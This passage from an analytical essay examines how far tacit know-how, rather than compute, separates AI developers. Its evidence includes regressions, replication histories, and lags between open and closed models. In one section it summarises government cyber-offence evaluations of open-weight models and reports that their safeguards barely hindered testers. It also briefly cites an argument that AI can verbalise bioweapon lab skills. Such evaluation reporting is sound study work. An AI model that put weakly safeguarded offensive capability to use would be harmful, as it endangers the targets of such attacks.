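|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, earlier | 23 billion | 0.248 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.451 |
| Microsoft AI, final | 35 billion | 0.244 | 0.398 | 0.384 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 0.251 | 0.415 | 0.408 | 0.455 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49 billion | 0.240 | 0.394 | 0.379 | 0.434 |

Microsoft AI's errors fell by 2 to 4 per cent, with about 1.5 times the training compute. DeepSeek improved more between its two models on every test, but its newer model is also larger, and the table doesn't show how much text each was trained on. The table can't show how much of either company's improvement came from what it learned and how much came from building larger models.

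The report shows more clearly what the company carried over from one generation to the next. Several of its private evaluations use conversations and coding sessions from internal tests of earlier models, so a developer making its first model has no equivalent. The company needs private tests because answers to public benchmarks are widely copied online. It scores every new model relative to the same in-house reference model, which keeps old results useful. In one case, data meant to improve coding also improved scores on obscure general knowledge. The company traced such misleading results to leaked test questions, and warns that its methods for removing these are imperfect.

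A developer also accumulates negative results. When Microsoft AI trained a model on the successful reasoning of an earlier one, choosing the shortest examples worked less well than choosing at random. Including examples with wrong final answers made little difference. Rewarding the model directly for varied choices worked less well than adjusting the clipping limit. Each result takes one sentence to report, but a rival that hadn't read them might spend weeks trying the same ideas. Microsoft AI has published these three and presumably has many more unpublished ones.

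### Retraining GPT-4

In April 2025, OpenAI released a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the hundreds of people who built GPT-4.5. Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine learning work on pretraining, guessed five to ten people. He had some basis for this, because OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability, with a much smaller team.

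The estimate assumes that the five to ten people have OpenAI's software, data and clusters. By then, much of what the company had learned was in its code, and ten people who left without that code would need far more help. GPT-4 was also more than two years old, so the comparison shows how much easier it had become to repeat an old result, not how easily anyone could build the next model.

Some of OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 didn't carry over to GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. The new run needed more computing power than one cluster could supply, so the team had to change how it managed the state of the training job. During the run, the engineers eventually traced several apparently unrelated faults to one rare bug in PyTorch's function for adding numbers. That explanation had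 been among the least popular when they voted on the likely causes.

Daniel Selsam, another member of the team, said that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. The physicist told Collins almost exactly the same thing about the helium-neon laser.

### How people take know-how with them

Anthropic spun out of OpenAI in 2021, and its founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They could take what they knew about training large models to a company that had never trained one. Staff also move back, as when several founders of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after the start-up's launch. Informal talk probably spreads know-how as well. Denain and Wu list rumours among the ways that followers learn, but nobody has measured how much they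 learn from rumours.

Employers in California can do little to stop employees from leaving for a competitor, because the state won't enforce nearly all non-compete agreements. Britain allows these agreements within limits, and some Google DeepMind staff there reportedly have to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. American trade-secret law lets an employer sue over confidential information, but a federal court can't bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know. Employees may also use the general skills they have learned. A company can therefore act more easily against a departing engineer who copied a file than against one who remembers which experiments failed, and it can do almost nothing to stop a competitor from benefiting from an engineer's good judgement.

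In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. While working with Chinese start-ups, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. Prosecutors could point to the specific documents he had uploaded.

xAI had more trouble when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to get its secrets, and alleged that some of them had taken source code or other files. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Evidence that an employee took files doesn't establish that the new employer asked for them or used them.

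DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing quickly. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which accumulates know-how and builds a culture that can innovate. This also explains why the company could publish so much without losing that advantage. Liang had an interest in crediting the team, since he was recruiting, and a team is a weaker defence if rivals can hire its members away.

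### Meta's rebuilt team

Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but developers were disappointed with the model. By then, only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, published in 2023, still worked at Meta. Several of the others had gone to the French developer Mistral AI, which two of them co-founded. This looks like the kind of turnover that, according to the ambulance study, causes forgetting. It is weak evidence, though, because hundreds of other people had worked on Llama since the first paper.

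In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with unusually large pay packages, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, the laboratory's chief scientist. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

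Meta's recovery suggests that a company with plenty of compute can fairly quickly buy much of the know-how it lacks. But hiring may not explain the whole recovery, because Meta also bought more chips and its new team could read another year of published research, including DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model. Meta's spending on hiring still shows how much it valued experienced people.

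### Late entrants

Most companies that caught up quickly hired experienced researchers and bought compute. xAI started in 2023 with founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, including Greg Yang, co-inventor of muP, and Jimmy Ba, co-inventor of Adam. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models of the time.

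Microsoft AI also started with experienced people. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, along with most of the staff of his start-up Inflection AI, which had already trained large models. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The new group published its first in-house reasoning model a little over two years later. Its efficiency gains are therefore evidence of how fast an experienced team can improve with thousands of chips, but a poor guide to how beginners would do.

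Yi Tay's start-up, Reka, drew on experience to match other models with less compute, but those models were not the strongest of the time.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a late entrant doesn't have to hire people who have already built a frontier model. Liang said that the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had nobody who had returned from overseas and was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. They weren't complete beginners, though, because DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that had run large computing clusters for years and had bought about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips before American export controls took effect. DeepSeek released its first large language model in late 2023, its second generation in May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 that December, so the team trained three generations in little more than a year.

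DeepSeek had compute, strong engineers and a large published literature to draw on, and it gained the experience it lacked by training one model after another. This suggests that hiring veterans can save time but isn't essential. It is harder to say how often this approach works, because a company that buys thousands of chips, hires talented graduates and ends up with a mediocre model attracts much less attention.

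## How much of the gap between developers is know-how

The histories of DeepSeek, xAI and Meta show that developers can catch up, but not how much of the gap between developers comes from know-how rather than compute. One way to estimate this is to compare many models and see whether some developers regularly get more out of the same compute.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected it for guessing, and explained it by four things: the compute used in training, the period in which the model came out, the company that made it, and whatever was left over. In symbols,

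$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ as a fraction, $c_i$ is its training compute and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The period effect $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in period $t$, so it captures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect $\nu_j$, the "secret sauce" of the title, is the same for every model from developer $j$. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to model $i$. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can take any value, so the formula never predicts a score above 100 per cent.

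The estimate of $\beta_c$ was 0.789, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Dividing any other effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. For the last of the three periods, $\delta_t$ was 0.692, so shared progress was worth a factor of

$$M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Oddly, all of this gain was already present in the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

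Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in log-odds, and 47 per cent remained unexplained. The developer explained between 14 and 34 per cent, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included. Models from the same company also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

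The picture is different at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent. The regression divides the improvement as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
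| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

Compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, which would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. That percentage is harder to interpret than the changes in the table because it depends on the baseline chosen for compute, and a logarithmic scale has no natural zero.

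### What the developer effect measures

The coefficients imply these efficiencies, relative to small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Borderline |
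| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

This ranking probably doesn't measure skill. DeepSeek, which is known for getting good results from limited compute, comes last. Microsoft's models in this period were mainly the small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text. NVIDIA made one of its most efficient models, Minitron 4B, by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only the retraining and not the training of the larger model, which would make NVIDIA look more efficient than it was.

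The ranking also changes with the size of the models. Among the larger half of the ten companies' models, NVIDIA falls from first place to last, and the coefficients imply that it is about 22,000 times less efficient than the next company. That gap is too large to be a difference in know-how. In the same group, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about four times DeepSeek's, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of OpenAI's estimate.

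Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models in the developer effect, along with engineering, so they don't attribute it to craft alone. Focusing on particular benchmarks can also raise the effect. When they repeated the analysis on hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which they think may reflect some developers' deliberate work on mathematics. A rival could acquire some of these advantages by buying data or distilling a stronger model.

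In other ways the developer effect is too narrow, because it misses some know-how. Keeping thousands of chips working on one run takes know-how, but the regression counts the result as more compute. The developer effect also misses the benefit of getting more FLOP from each chip-hour. And because each developer has one fixed effect for the whole period, anything a company learned between 2022 and 2025 goes into the residual. The unexplained 47 per cent may therefore include a lot of know-how, along with luck and differences of purpose.

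The data have problems too. The 770 entries from the main leaderboard come from only 211 base models, so many entries are adaptations of the same model and not independent evidence. Closed developers rarely publish their compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates. The one for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI tentatively estimates for xAI's later Grok 4. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also reran the analysis without these estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, and compute accounted for 1.5 of the increase in log-odds. (Their table gives the total increase as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.)

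Compute therefore remains important after these checks, at least for the models in the sample. But the method excludes reasoning models, and it estimates compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning. The data also end in March 2025, before many developers made long reinforcement learning runs central to their work. Those runs have fewer published rules than pretraining, so know-how may matter more there.

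If know-how were the main difference between frontier developers, their models would score very differently even when trained with similar compute. The regression shows such differences mostly among small models. Its estimates at the frontier are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion either way. OpenAI's estimated tenfold advantage has a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.2 to 550 times, even when the effect of compute is treated as exact. Nearly all of OpenAI's models were large, so there is little data to separate the effect of the company's skill from that of its scale.

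### Replicating GPT-3

Case studies can show what followers lacked. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He concluded that the main obstacle to building such a model was access to compute, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas weren't serious obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

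It took 23 months from the publication of GPT-3 for anyone to complete a deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B. An earlier attempt by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had not succeeded. Cottier estimated the costs as follows:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
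| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain part of the fall in cost, and Cottier also credits published methods and open-source software. The delay overstates the difficulty of the work, since Meta's training run took only about two months. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Cottier thought that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be.

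Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill. With about $2 million for compute, a developer in 2022 would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures and less efficient training, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. This suggests that having the best staff and hardware reduced the compute budget needed by roughly a factor of five. The estimate is rough, with a range of $0.5 million to $5 million for the smaller budget and $3 million to $30 million for the larger.

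Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for an average project. This ratio doesn't measure their relative importance, because it leaves out the cost of finding and attracting people, and a company that can afford the salary can't always hire someone with rare experience. If know-how had been the larger obstacle, there should have been well-funded companies that tried to build a model like GPT-3 and failed. Rethink Priorities reports no such case, although companies seldom announce these failures. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of this type had come from a company with AI expertise and more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. Because the successful developers had both money and expertise, their success doesn't show how a well-funded beginner would have done.

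### How far behind open models are

A more recent measure is the time it takes the best open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones. This requires a scale that can compare models across years, since any one benchmark soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

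$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. As in the DPO loss, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through models that have taken both.

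The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with continuously updated data. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, up from an estimate of three months in October 2025. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher, rather than just not significantly lower.

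On another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open model can therefore match one closed model within months of its release and still be far behind the leader.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, both measured in autumn 2026.

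A lag of four to seven months behind the leading companies is strong evidence that frontier work doesn't depend mainly on skills that take years to pass on, at least for the best followers. Even the leading closed developers weren't at the same level. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models in 2025 were within about 0.2 units of capability of one another. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so that spread was equal to about four months of progress.

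The lag alone is still a poor measure of know-how, because distillation can shorten it and a chip shortage can lengthen it. It also describes only the most successful open developer at any given time, not a newcomer.

### Why catching up can cost less than leading

Followers usually reach a given level of capability with less compute than the leader used. Researchers call the yearly fall in the compute needed "algorithmic progress", although much of it may come from better data. Earlier research on models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the pretraining compute needed fell about threefold a year. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year when post-training is included.

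The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, looked specifically at followers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

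| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | About 3.4× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold improvement, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Leading developers probably improve more slowly than this, but their rate is very hard to measure because a proper test would require training a model with old methods and a modern budget, which nobody has a reason to pay for.

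Catching up takes less compute than leading, partly because the leader has already found methods that work. University of Chicago researchers found, in a review published by Epoch AI, that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower that reads about such an advance can skip most of those experiments. Distillation also saves compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Ho's review. Some of the apparent saving is an illusion, because the first model to reach a given level of performance may have used far more compute than it needed.

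Small followers may gain less from new methods than large ones. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The models tested were tiny, so it isn't clear that the Transformer's advantage keeps growing at the scale of current models.

Ho notes that one of his earlier estimates wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, an assumption that rules out differences in know-how. Correcting it could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

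Even so, these rates allow a rough test of whether a follower lacked know-how. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Kimi used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-5 used about 11 times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵. If general progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, it would account for a factor of about three over those five and a half months. The trend therefore predicts that Moonshot would need nearly four times the compute it used, whereas a follower short of know-how should have needed more than the trend predicts. Distillation or a focus on public benchmarks could explain the difference, and Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But if Moonshot lacked some of OpenAI's know-how, it had found ways to make up for it.

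## Know-how as a barrier to states and small groups

Moonshot and the other close followers already had skilled teams and large clusters, which most governments and small groups lack. Researchers who study weapons have argued for decades about how much a lack of know-how holds such groups back.

### Nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb design depends on skills that exist only in people. If the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

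Much of their evidence comes from how slowly other countries copied the American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the argument, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took longer still, even though it had scientists who had worked on the American bomb.

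These delays don't measure know-how alone, because both countries also had to make plutonium. A better test took place inside the United States, which opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, reports that one failed so badly that it left the test tower standing. This is close to an experiment nobody can run in frontier AI, which is to give an outsider all of a developer's documents and resources and see whether it succeeds. But the Livermore designers also made their task harder by trying new designs and materials instead of copying existing ones.

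Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but won't stop a determined state. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied a different step, enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million.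 By comparison, the wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people.

Foreign help still saved time. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. An early study for the American government had found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

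Kemp's account and MacKenzie and Spinardi's can both be right, because a basic centrifuge is a much simpler goal than an advanced warhead. The centrifuge design also stayed the same for decades while ordinary engineering improved, so it became easier to build. A fixed level of AI ability, such as GPT-4's, likewise gets easier to reach every year, but a country that wants to match the frontier must reach a level that keeps rising.

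Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research and development programme remains hard. He thought Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions had held it back, and that Iraq's possibly had too. Libya had bought equipment from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

### Biological weapons

In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey dispute the long-held scholarly view that hands-on laboratory skill is a barrier to biological weapons. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that "tacit knowledge" is a mixture of separate abilities, and that AI models can put much of the necessary guidance into words. They conclude that many AI developers underestimate the risk because they still treat this skill as a barrier in their safety tests.

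This is close to the economists' view that most tacit knowledge is knowledge nobody has written down. Unlike a manual, a model can also answer follow-up questions. But Brent and McKelvey base their case on their own framework and on conversations with models, not on a laboratory trial with beginners. In Collins's laser study, learning from a middleman who had never built the device didn't work, and it isn't clear how much better a beginner would do with an AI model as the middleman.

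### Japan's technical books

Economic history provides a larger sample than weapons programmes do. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, studied what happened when Japan translated Western technical knowledge during the Meiji period (1868–1912).

In 1870, 84 per cent of the technical books in a sample of 33 languages were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese translators could not easily catch up because their language had no words for much of the new machinery. It lacked the kind of codebook that Cowan, David and Foray described. The Japanese government paid for dictionaries that set standard terms, and government employees made up at least 74 per cent of the identifiable translators. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

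To find out which industries stood to gain, Juhász and colleagues compared the words in each industry's English technical manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. They used cosine similarity:

$$\text{relevance}_k = \frac{m_k \cdot p}{|m_k|\,|p|}$$

Here $m_k$ is the count of each word in the manuals of industry $k$, and $p$ is the count of each word in the patents. Suppose there are only two words, "spindle" and "kiln", and "spindle" appears three times in the patents and "kiln" once. A cotton manual with four uses of "spindle" and one of "kiln" scores about 1.0, while a charcoal manual with only "kiln" scores about 0.3. The measure doesn't depend on which books Japan chose to translate, so it can't simply reflect a decision to translate books for industries that were already growing.

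Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster. Other regions outside the industrial core showed no such pattern on average, while regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a weaker one. In Japan, the pattern appeared only after the books became available. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 per cent by 1896.

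The timing makes it hard to credit Japan's opening to trade in 1858 or the political reforms that began in 1868. Schooling is harder to rule out, because the share of boys in elementary school rose from 58 per cent in 1879 to 91 per cent in 1890, just as the books were arriving. Juhász and colleagues treat education as part of what allowed Japan to use the books, and claim only that access to written knowledge may have been necessary, not that it was enough.

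The Japanese government also acquired know-how by hiring 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who together provided more than 9,500 person-years of work. In *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, Braguinsky traced know-how in Japan's cotton-spinning industry to individual engineers. He found that after a decade of failure, the industry succeeded once it had enough competition and the right people to pass the knowledge on. Cotton mills also trained their workers with translated manuals, so the manuals and the engineers probably made each other more useful.

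Most of the technology in the study was decades old by the time Japan adopted it. The result is therefore good evidence that codification helps a country catch up with established methods, but it provides little evidence about how to reach a frontier that is still advancing.

### Having a model and building one

A group that wants a capable AI model may not need to build one. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run a model like GPT-3 themselves, many more than could build one. Running one copy for a day cost about $240, and setting it up would take a very good computer science graduate about three months.

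Current models are larger, but the cost of running one is still modest. Inkling's uncompressed weights would need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus some working space. At $2 an hour per chip, that is roughly $50 an hour. Free software handles most of the difficult parts of serving the model.

For these users, the important delay is the time until someone releases a capable enough model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this delay for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

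AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
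| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The headline range therefore leaves out V4-Pro's result on the long attack, where it did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. They also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and a determined user might do better.

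The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills on par with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Neither result shows how quickly open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026.

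The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

A small group that downloads GLM-5.2 gets the result of Z.ai's know-how without learning any of it. Stolen weights would have the same effect with no delay. The group would still struggle to improve the model much, since that takes experienced engineers and a lot of compute, as it did for Cursor.

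### South Korea's competition

South Korea set out to learn how to build models as well as to have them. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five groups of companies to develop models from scratch, with government help that included chips, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The groups would compete, and the ministry would eliminate some in stages.

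They built large models quickly. SK Telecom (2025) unveiled one with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, less than five months after the selection. SK Telecom wasn't a beginner, but this still suggests that an established technology company can train a large model without first spending years learning how.

The harder problem was deciding what "from scratch" meant. Digital Today reports that the ministry said fine-tuning a foreign model didn't count. Then the head of another Korean start-up alleged that Upstage, one of the five, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights. But these weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated models can have a high similarity. For example, the cosine similarity of (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) is 0.98.

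Upstage answered by showing its training logs, checkpoints and experimental data at a public session in January 2026, according to KoreaTechDesk. Its accuser apologised. A final model may not show its origin clearly, but a company that trained it should have a record of the whole run, including the failures.

Naver Cloud had used ready-made weights from Alibaba for its encoder, the component that turns images into numbers the language model can use. The ministry eliminated the company that month for failing the project's sovereignty requirements (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). A second group, led by NC AI, was also eliminated, and LG AI Research came first (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). The ministry then considered awarding separate points for different degrees of independence (Asia Business Daily,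 *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*, 2026).

The rule makes sense if the aim is to give teams practice, since a team that downloads an encoder learns less about making one. Microsoft AI's model would probably pass, because it used other companies' designs but its own trained weights. The drawback is that teams use scarce compute on a part they could have downloaded.

By August 2026 Upstage, SK Telecom and LG were still in the competition. But Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the project because it thought Korean models were so far behind the frontier. The gap could reflect know-how, but the teams also had much less hardware than the leaders. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that the three would receive 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips. Even if each team got that many, it would have about an eighth as many as Microsoft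 AI used for its main pretraining run.

### Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

Switzerland's Apertus is a better test of what developers can do with compute but without a frontier company's experience. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They used up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. They built on NVIDIA's Megatron software and public datasets, including those from FineWeb, and published their own data recipe and code. Three years earlier, Cottier had found no model like GPT-3 that universities had built alone.

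Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, 20 times as much as GPT-3 and slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than five months later and was far stronger at mathematics and programming, a difference that compute alone can't explain.

The comparison also doesn't isolate know-how, because the Swiss team had different goals. It removed the text of websites that had opted out of AI training, even from older crawls, and put unusual effort into covering more than 1,000 languages. Apertus uses every parameter for every token, while Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that achieves better performance with the same amount of computation. Apertus also had no long stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the methods involved were public, so the Swiss team had access to the basic ideas but had less experience of making them work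 together.

The United Arab Emirates has tried both building and borrowing:

| Model | Released | What the developer borrowed | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Published methods, rented Amazon chips | A full model on 3.5 trillion tokens |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 | Reasoning |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | Published methods | Its own 70-billion-parameter base, then reasoning |

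Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was among the best open models when it came out, but the institute's later models didn't stay near the frontier. This suggests that money and a capable team can produce one good model more easily than they can sustain a series. K2 Think came from an Abu Dhabi university and the technology company G42. Its developers claimed it could compete with much larger models at mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data contained some of the test problems. K2 Think would have failed South Korea's rule, though its successor probably would have passed.

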